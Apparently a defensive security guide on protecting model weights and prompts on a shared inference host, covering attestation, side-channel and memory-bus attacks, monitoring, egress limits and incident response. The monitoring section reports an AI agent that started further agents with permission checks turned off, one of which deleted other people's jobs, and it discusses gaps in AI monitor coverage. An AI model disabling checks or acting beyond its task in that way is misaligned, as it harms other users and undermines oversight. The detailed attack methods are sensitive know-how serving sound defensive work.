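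1. The host starts an encrypted virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor also records a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine starts with.
2. The GPU starts in protected mode. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), it runs only firmware that it can authenticate. It also keeps the host out of its memory. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other.
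3. The virtual machine asks the key server for the key. The key server sends back a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its firmware version and the random number. The GPU signs a report on its own state. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected containers across many machines, combines the two reports and bases its trust in the whole machine on the processor's.
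5. The key server checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the software and firmware are on its list of approved versions. This procedure is called attestation.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU.

To protect prompts as well, the network encryption has to end inside the virtual machine and not at a proxy on the host.

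Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved image allows remote login, an administrator can wait for a successful attestation and then log in. Anyone who can add an image to the approved list can obtain the weights, so this list is the most important place to require approval by two people.

The list should also exclude old firmware. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced high-severity flaws in some versions of the TDX module, the trusted code between the host and the virtual machine. Intel fixed them with firmware updates, but the updates don't help if the key server still accepts the old versions.

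*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) reports that Meta uses confidential computing for AI features in WhatsApp, that Anthropic has developed a trusted loader for confidential inference, and that OpenAI has proposed trusted hardware for advanced AI. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research company IDC, which found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The survey covered all kinds of workloads, so the share of language models that run under this protection may be much smaller.

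### What the host's owner can still do

The host's owner still decides when the encrypted virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, and handles its network and disk traffic. They can stop the service, slow it down or delete the encrypted weights. They can also see when requests arrive, how much data goes in and out, and how long each answer takes. Confidential computing therefore does not protect availability, and the owner has better opportunities for timing attacks than any co-tenant.

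### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared one machine's performance with protection on and off. The machine had an Intel processor with TDX and eight B200s, data-centre GPUs from the generation after the H100.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly decode | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two series of runs |
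| The same model | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion parameters) | 1 | About 2% |
| Serving Qwen models with unmodified software | 1 | 35% to 39% |
| Serving Qwen models with adapted software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Training models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10% to 13% |

The large loss with unmodified software comes mainly from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each one. In a test program that needed 181 commands for one decode step, the step took 6.4 milliseconds with protection and 2.6 without. When the program instead recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command, the step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

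Traffic between GPUs is the other main cause of slowdown. MiniMax-M2.7 lost less speed on four GPUs than on eight because the GPUs exchanged less encrypted data, and four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. An operator should therefore avoid spreading a protected model over more GPUs than it needs.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures. Their method is sound because they changed only the protection between paired runs. However, they did not measure attestation or how long a protected machine takes to start, or test whether the protection works.

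The example host's H100s offer less protection than B200s. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that an H100 encrypts its traffic with the processor but not with other GPUs over NVLink, the fast direct connection between them. To keep traffic between GPUs secret, a model running on several H100s has to send it through the host in encrypted form, which is likely to be considerably slower.

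### TDXRay and the prompts in an encrypted virtual machine

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can still find out which parts of memory a program uses. Hornetz and colleagues acted as a hostile host and recovered prompts from a virtual machine protected by TDX. They attacked the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, so the entries it reads reveal the text.

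TDX lets the host block a page of the virtual machine's memory, for example to move the machine to other hardware. When the virtual machine next uses a blocked page, the processor hands control to the host and reports the page's address. The host then unblocks the page and lets the machine continue. The researchers repeated this to list every page the tokenizer used. They then tested the processor's cache to narrow each access from 4,096 bytes to 64, which was usually enough to identify the table entry.

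The attacker first has to find the table in memory. With Llama 3.2, this took about 4,000 prompts and six hours, and the result stayed valid until the server restarted. After finding the table, the attacker needed to observe each user's prompt only once.

The researchers tested 500 short questions on each model and perfectly recovered 287 with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. They also used invented personal profiles as prompts, and recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. Tokenizing a question took less than 0.4 seconds on average during the attack, so a user would hardly have noticed the delay.

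Both models had only 1 billion parameters and ran on the CPU, in a virtual machine with one core. Moving the model to a GPU would probably not prevent the attack, because servers normally tokenize on the CPU. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once might be harder to attack. The researchers tested only the inference program llama.cpp, so an attacker would have to adapt the method to vLLM. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, only its vocabulary, which companies often take from a public model. The attack can't expose the weights, because it reveals memory addresses but not the data stored there.

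*TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's response that software inside the virtual machine can prevent such attacks. It also reports that AMD described the techniques as known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Hornetz and colleagues tested a software remedy, a table that the tokenizer reads in the same pattern whatever the text. Each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, a 2,000-token prompt would need 20 milliseconds.

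Intel is therefore right that software can close this leak. But each tokenizer's developers have to add the protection, and other parts of the server may leak in the same way. Hornetz and colleagues would prefer a change to TDX that lets a virtual machine forbid the host from blocking its pages. Until TDX changes, an operator who promises users that administrators cannot read their prompts should check that the tokenizer has this protection.

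### TEE.fail and access to the memory bus

An attacker who can open the machine can also attack the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, which the researchers first made public in October 2025. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets them record the signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering irons.

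The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but it always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker can't decrypt the data but can recognise it when it reappears. Chuang and colleagues used this against the Intel software that signs attestation reports. To make a signature, the software uses secret numbers to choose which entries to read from a small table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry, watched which entries the software read, and calculated the signing key.

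An attacker with this key can use any computer to forge a TDX report that appears to come from a genuine machine with all its security updates. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model's front end without any protection and still passed both checks.

The attack endangers the weights even though the interposer never records them. A key server that trusts a forged report will send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker can read everything.

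The attack requires more than brief physical access, because the attacker must also control the host. The interposer can monitor only one of the processor's memory channels, so the researchers had to modify the host's kernel to put the right data on that channel. They also had to pause the signing software at the right moments. AMD's processors are vulnerable to a similar attack. On Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from an encrypted virtual machine, even though a newer feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

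Neither manufacturer intends to fix the problem in current products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

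The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards and technicians but not its remote administrators. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the operator at all, and TEE.fail shows that they still have to trust everyone who can open the machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services have responded by checking that a machine is in a known data centre or by accepting reports only from listed processors.

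### CloakLM and the layout of GPU memory

The weights also sit in the GPU's memory, and sources disagree about whether newer GPUs encrypt them there. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the H100 does not and that its successor, the B100, does. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CloakLM* that both generations keep the weights unencrypted and only control who can read them, because encryption would slow every read. An operator should assume that the weights are unencrypted until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

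CloakLM is a software defence that makes copied GPU memory harder to interpret. Inference servers normally store a model's weights in long, continuous stretches in a predictable order, so an attacker who copies the raw memory can reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their pages across the GPU's memory. It also fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows an attacker copying data over it.

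Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs. Without it, they reassembled up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 MB in the same time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The defence has little effect on performance. It lengthened start-up by 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. Each later reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Reshuffling did not measurably slow answers as long as it happened no more than once every 1,500 steps.

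However, the attacker in this test used a simple method, trying different orders of the memory segments until the model gave a known answer. If the company had developed its model from a public one, an attacker could instead compare each scattered page with the public weights to work out where it belongs. An eight-minute copy also would not deter an attacker who has several hours. The evidence for attacks on the connection to the processor is weaker still, because the researchers simulated the snooping device in software and reconstructed only a small classifier.

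CloakLM also depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers being trustworthy. It therefore offers no protection against administrators, who can look up where the server has put each page. It does not hide prompts either. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder, not impossible. They argue that confidential computing slows inference by 10% to 20%, but the measurements on B200s suggest that this no longer holds for newer hardware. An operator with such hardware should use confidential computing first and consider CloakLM as an addition.

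### The administrators and the rack technician of the example host

The company should start with its two administrators' everyday access. It should remove their permanent root rights, require approval for each root session and apply the same rules to the management controller. With only two administrators, neither could get approval while the other was on holiday, so a third person, perhaps from the security team, should also be able to approve requests. For emergencies, the company can keep a separate root credential whose use alerts several people.

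Putting the company's model in an encrypted virtual machine is a bigger step. On the present H100s, the six GPUs would have to exchange their data through the host, which could slow the model too much. The company can wait until it next buys hardware, unless its users' prompts are especially sensitive. On B200s, the loss of speed would probably be a few per cent. The key server and the list of approved images would then need administrators other than these two, and the company would have to collect GPU monitoring figures inside the virtual machine.

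The customer on the seventh GPU could benefit sooner because they use only one H100, so the unencrypted NVLink connection doesn't matter. If the company starts the customer's virtual machine with TDX or SEV-SNP and the GPU in protected mode, the customer can check the attestation before loading any data. They would then no longer have to rely on the administrators' honesty, though a hostile administrator could still try an attack like TDXRay. The customer would also still have to trust the technician.

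Because the technician could take a disk home, the company should encrypt every disk and keep the keys off the host. It should also protect the host's start-up settings with a password and configure the host to start only approved software. Otherwise, the technician could start the host from a disk of their own that contains the modified kernel TEE.fail requires. A TDX report would not reveal this, because it covers the virtual machine and the processor's firmware but not the host's operating system.

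Fitting an interposer means shutting the machine down and opening it. The company should send two people whenever a rack needs opening, put tamper-evident seals on the case and investigate every unexplained shutdown. If it finds signs of an interposer, it has to remove the device, take the processor off the approved list and replace the processor too, because the attacker may already have the signing key and could use it to forge reports that the key server would trust.

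## Monitoring the host

An attacker who gets past a host's access controls may still leave traces, such as a new process, an unusual container or a burst of outgoing data. These traces help only if they are recorded where the attacker can't delete them and somebody checks the record in time. The example company needs several kinds of record because each covers only part of what happens on the host.

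### What each source of evidence records

| Source | What it records | Attacks it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and proxy logs | Time, customer, path, result and size of each request | Requests for forbidden paths, use of a stolen API key | Anything that bypasses the web interface |
| Kernel audit and process events | Programs started, chosen files opened, and the account responsible | A shell under the server account, an unexpected read of the weight files | Activity inside virtual machines, and hostile code inside a process that is already running |
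| Container-engine events | New containers and their settings | A privileged container, or one with the host's disk mounted | Escapes that start no new container |
| GPU telemetry | Load, memory use, power, memory errors and resets | Rowhammer, an unexpected program on a GPU | What a program computes |
| Network flows | Addresses, ports, times and bytes sent | Port scans, large outgoing transfers | The content of the traffic |

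The best alerts are for events that almost never happen in normal operation. An inference server reads its weight files only when it starts, so the company can log every read of those files and investigate any that doesn't coincide with a restart. The server may start compilers and other helper programs while it loads, but it doesn't need to open a shell once it is answering requests. A shell running under its account at that point suggests that somebody has exploited a flaw such as unsafe deserialization.

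Linux's audit system records only the events that an administrator selected beforehand. It can also record the account a person first logged in with, which stays the same after they become root. The company can then tell which of its two administrators issued a command, unless one was using the other's account.

A decoy produces even fewer false alarms. The company could leave a fake access key on the host and set up an alert for when anyone tries it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it uses such honeypots to protect its weights, along with central logs and automated alerts.

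### Attacks that look like normal activity

A compromised dependency inside the server needs no new process and opens no file that the server wouldn't open anyway, so the kernel's records look normal. The company may notice this attacker only when the stolen data leaves the host.

Timing attacks also make no forbidden requests. The attacker's program looks like any other GPU job, and the slowdown it causes may be small. An ordinary alert for slow answers would have caught PolicySniff but probably not SparLeak.

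Anyone who controls the kernel can stop the monitor or change the data it receives. The host should therefore send its records immediately to another machine with different administrators. An attacker who becomes root can still send false records or stop sending them, but can't delete those already sent. If the records stop arriving, that should trigger an alert, because an attacker may stop the monitor before doing anything else.

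Some monitoring fails because it covers too little. A security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic checks the internal use of its own AI models. One monitor examined 25% of significant actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor picks requests independently at that rate, the chance that it sees at least one of an attacker's n requests is

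1 − 0.998^n.

The monitor has an 18% chance of capturing at least one of 100 requests, and the chance rises to 50% at about 350 requests. Even if it captures a request, it may fail to detect the attack.

In another incident from the same commentary, an employee outside the monitoring system gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many of other people's jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

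More coverage also produces more alarms to sort. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a monitor that caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks by AI agents. In real use, the monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. The company in the example will face the same problem on a smaller scale if it uses a model to watch the code its own model writes.

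### Detectors for attacks on the GPU

There seems to be no published detector of GPU timing attacks or GPU Rowhammer with a measured false-alarm rate. That rate matters for a detector that runs continuously. If a detector checked each of the host's eight GPUs once a minute and had a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 115 false alarms a day.

*ShadowScope* (2025) describes a monitor that uses side-channel signals to check whether a GPU program is behaving as expected. The paper reports tests of one version against a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its own memory, and against an attack on two image-recognition networks. Both attacks target the monitored program, so the tests give little evidence of whether the monitor would detect a neighbour who only measures time. The tested version also needs extra circuits in every compute unit of the GPU, so an operator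 can't install it on an existing card.

The best available detector for Rowhammer is the GPU's own error correction. In the GPUThor experiment, it detected all but one of the errors it could not repair. The card reports memory errors only when error correction is on. A single error can be enough for a takeover, so the company should investigate the first one rather than wait for a pattern. Ageing memory can also cause errors, and the experiment does not show how often an investigation would find only a harmless fault.

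### How much time a limit on outgoing traffic buys

A thief usually has to send the weights over the network, and their size makes this slow. The time in seconds is

time = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second.

A 1 TB model takes 8,000 seconds (2.2 hours) to transfer at 1 Gbit/s and 800,000 seconds (9.3 days) at 10 Mbit/s. The company's six GPUs hold only 480 GB, so its model must be smaller. We assume it has 400 billion 8-bit parameters, or 400 GB.

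A thief can also shrink the model before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes grouping similar weights and storing a short code for each group. The compressed model works badly until the thief trains it further after the theft, a delay that the operator of a running service could not accept but a thief can. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression.

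| What leaves the host | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 32 hours |
| The company's model | 400 GB | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 58 GB | 8 minutes | 13 hours |
| Prompt of 2,000 tokens | 8 KB | 0.06 milliseconds | 6 milliseconds |

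The compressed rows are a pessimistic case. Brown and colleagues also compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to about 1.5 bits per parameter, and its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained it on much less text. They suggest larger models may shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, but they did not test such a model's answers. Compressing the weights also takes a lot of computation, which the company might notice on its GPUs or processors.

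A cap on the transfer rate gives the company hours or days to detect the theft of a model, but too little time to detect the theft of a prompt or an access key.

The company can set a stricter limit by capping the total data sent each day. A rate cap has to allow for busy moments, and 10 Mbit/s sustained all day adds up to 108 GB. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues for limiting the total because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. Compressing answers before sending them allows a tighter limit, because text compresses more easily than weights.

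Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. For 10,000 users, that is 300 MB a day. Even if the company allows 5 GB a day to cover heavy users and streaming overhead, an attacker would need 80 days to send out the full model and about 12 to send out the compressed one. Allowing one generated image per user would add 15 GB a day and make the limit much weaker. A single limit for everyone would also let one customer use up the allowance and cut off the rest, so each customer needs a separate limit.

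### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the server could avoid a separate transfer by hiding pieces of the weights in answers to accounts they own. The choice of words carries the hidden data, while the text still reads normally. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days as

days = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of the text that can carry hidden data.

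They consider an attacker who controls 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily users. With text alone, a tenth of which carries hidden data, extracting a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters compressed 32-fold would take about 188 days. With one image per user each day, it would take less than four days. They assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, which gives the attacker an 83% chance of finishing undetected even in the slower case. The 0.1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

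This route is impractical on the example host. With the same proportion of accounts, the attacker would control 20 of the company's 10,000 accounts, and extracting the compressed model would take more than 2,000 years. A direct upload is a much greater concern for the company.

For large services, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers for hidden data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to choose one. A second, trusted server with the same model and random numbers can work out which token the first should have chosen. An attacker who hides data in the answers has to change some of those tokens. Small numerical differences between machines also change some tokens, so the checker has to accept a few tokens that it would nearly have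 chosen, and an attacker can hide a little data among those.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a 1 TB model on a service that sends about 1 TB a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Their paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻²% in another. A million checks a day would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate or about 100 at the second, and people could practically review only the lower number. Prompts remain exposed at either rate, because 0.5% of 1 TB is 5 GB, enough for about 600,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens.

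### Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to find out where its data was going, which made other attacks easier to detect.

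The controls were still in place in 2026. According to Anthropic's February risk report, they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists them among ten security controls but withholds caveats on six without identifying which six. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit in these descriptions, so outsiders can't calculate how much it would delay a theft. The protections as a whole are not meant to stop states with new attack methods or insiders with lasting access to the weights.

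Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a particular set of weights, according to an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap. While building it, the company began signing all internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless error. The update gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the prototype. Anthropic also plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

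### What monitoring gives away

Monitoring software needs broad access and often publishes what it collects, so it can help an attacker. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, for example, publishes GPU telemetry. Lava, a security company, scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could read the exporter's data without a password. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that these servers listed more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

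The data included each GPU's model, unique identifier, load, memory use, power consumption and errors. Lava also found 12,096 servers with special network cards whose Node Exporter, a program that reports on the rest of the machine, was public. Some revealed their host names and their kernel and firmware versions, which an attacker can use to look up known flaws. Where both exporters were open, Lava could connect the GPUs' activity to a particular server and network.

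Telemetry can also reveal what people are doing. NVIDIA describes a feature that labels GPU activity with the job responsible for it. This helps find waste, but it also shows job names to anyone who can read the telemetry. Le's *GPU Vulnerabilities*, a student paper about a university cluster, notes that charts of memory use and clock speed show how long a job runs. More detailed counters carry more risk, and *NVBleed* (2025) cites several earlier attacks that used GPU performance counters as side channels.

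About a quarter of the exposed servers also published the exporter's debugging pages, where each request could stay open for as long as the caller wanted. Many such requests at once could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. NVIDIA disclosed this flaw on 28 July 2026 as CVE-2026-47483, with a severity of 8.2. Lava found the pages open in NVIDIA's official container with default settings, so the operators had not necessarily made a mistake.

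Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* points out that an exporter crash would leave operators unable to see what their GPUs were doing. A local attacker could therefore crash the exporter shortly before attempting Rowhammer. The extra load could also slow the model. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) shows no known exploitation, but the entry dates from the day of publication.

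Help Net Security recommends version 4.8.2 or later as the fix, but AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists 4.8.2 and earlier as affected. An operator should install a version later than 4.8.2 if one exists, leave the debugging option off, and check that the pages under /debug/pprof are no longer reachable. The exporter should listen only on a private address, behind a firewall that allows connections only from the monitoring server. The database and dashboards that receive the data need the same protection.

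### Responding to a suspected compromise

Attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, even when the response after discovery is quick. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and could use it for several weeks, until an outsider reported them. Anthropic then contained the incident within 90 minutes. In 90 minutes, an attacker can send out 675 GB at 1 Gbit/s, which is more than the company's whole model, but less than 7 GB at 10 Mbit/s.

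If the company suspects that somebody has taken over the host, the order of its steps matters:

1. **Cut off outgoing traffic from outside the host.** A switch or separate firewall should do this, because root on the host can undo any rule there. The model goes offline, so the company has to decide in advance who may give the order. The machine should stay on, since a restart erases the contents of its memory.
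2. **Revoke the host's credentials from another machine.** This includes storage keys, API keys and administrators' sessions. A stolen storage key still works after the host is offline, so this step should follow within minutes. Nobody should log in to the host with a valuable password, which the attacker might record.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The company should save the off-host logs and copy the memory of the host and its virtual machines. An examination of the disk alone would miss an attack such as Copy Fail. The memory copies contain prompts and weights and need the same protection as the originals.
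4. **Work out how far the attacker got.** Investigators should start with the earliest suspicious event in the off-host records and check every system that the stolen credentials could open. If the attacker had the server account, the company should assume that they saw every prompt the server processed during that time.
5. **Rebuild the host.** Deleting the attacker's files is not enough after a root compromise. The company should reinstall from a trusted image, fix the original flaw, check the firmware, and restore weights whose checksums match a record kept elsewhere.
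6. **Inform the people affected, and watch the rebuilt host closely.** Customers may have to change passwords or keys that they included in prompts, so they need to hear before the investigation is complete.

The company should also choose its analysis tools before an attack. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, commercial AI services refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. An open model running locally completed the analysis in hours, without sending the attacker's data to another company.

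### A monitoring plan for the example host

The company should monitor the network first, because it can detect the theft of weights there even if the attacker controls the kernel. The inference server only has to answer the proxy, so any connection that its container opens to another destination should fail and raise an alert. If the server has to fetch images from approved websites, it should do so through a separate proxy. A firewall outside the host should enforce the 10 Mbit/s cap and the daily allowance, and alert the company when half of that allowance has been used.

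The customer's virtual machine needs its own limit on outbound traffic. The customer may have good reasons to upload large files, and an attacker who escaped from the virtual machine could send the company's weights out as part of that traffic. The company can agree on a normal daily volume with the customer and ask about anything above it.

On the host itself, a few alerts are enough to start with:

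- any read of the weight files except at a planned start, and any use of the decoy key
- a shell under the server account, or another process trying to read the server's memory
- a new container with privileged mode, the host's namespaces or access to the engine's socket
- a change to the firewall rules, or a new kernel module
- a memory error that a GPU can't repair, or an unexplained reset
- five minutes without records from any source

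The telemetry exporter on the host can now cover only the six GPUs that serve the model. The company should run a second exporter in the notebook users' virtual machine, under an account that neither user can access. The customer is responsible for monitoring the seventh GPU. Both of the company's exporters need a memory limit, so a flood of requests to either one can't slow the rest of the machine.

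The proxy should record who sent each request and how large the answer was, but not the text, because an attacker could also steal prompts from the logs. Without the text, the company could not use the wording of requests to recognise someone testing guesses against the prefix cache, but hundreds of requests for a single token each would still stand out. The log server should keep records for at least several months, since some attacks become visible only when investigators compare events over a long period.

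The company should test the plan twice a year by staging harmless versions of these attacks. An assessor could send out 10 GB of random data, start a privileged container that does nothing, and stop an exporter, then measure how long it takes a person to respond. If the upload takes two hours and nobody reacts until the next morning, the company needs a lower cap or someone on call at night.
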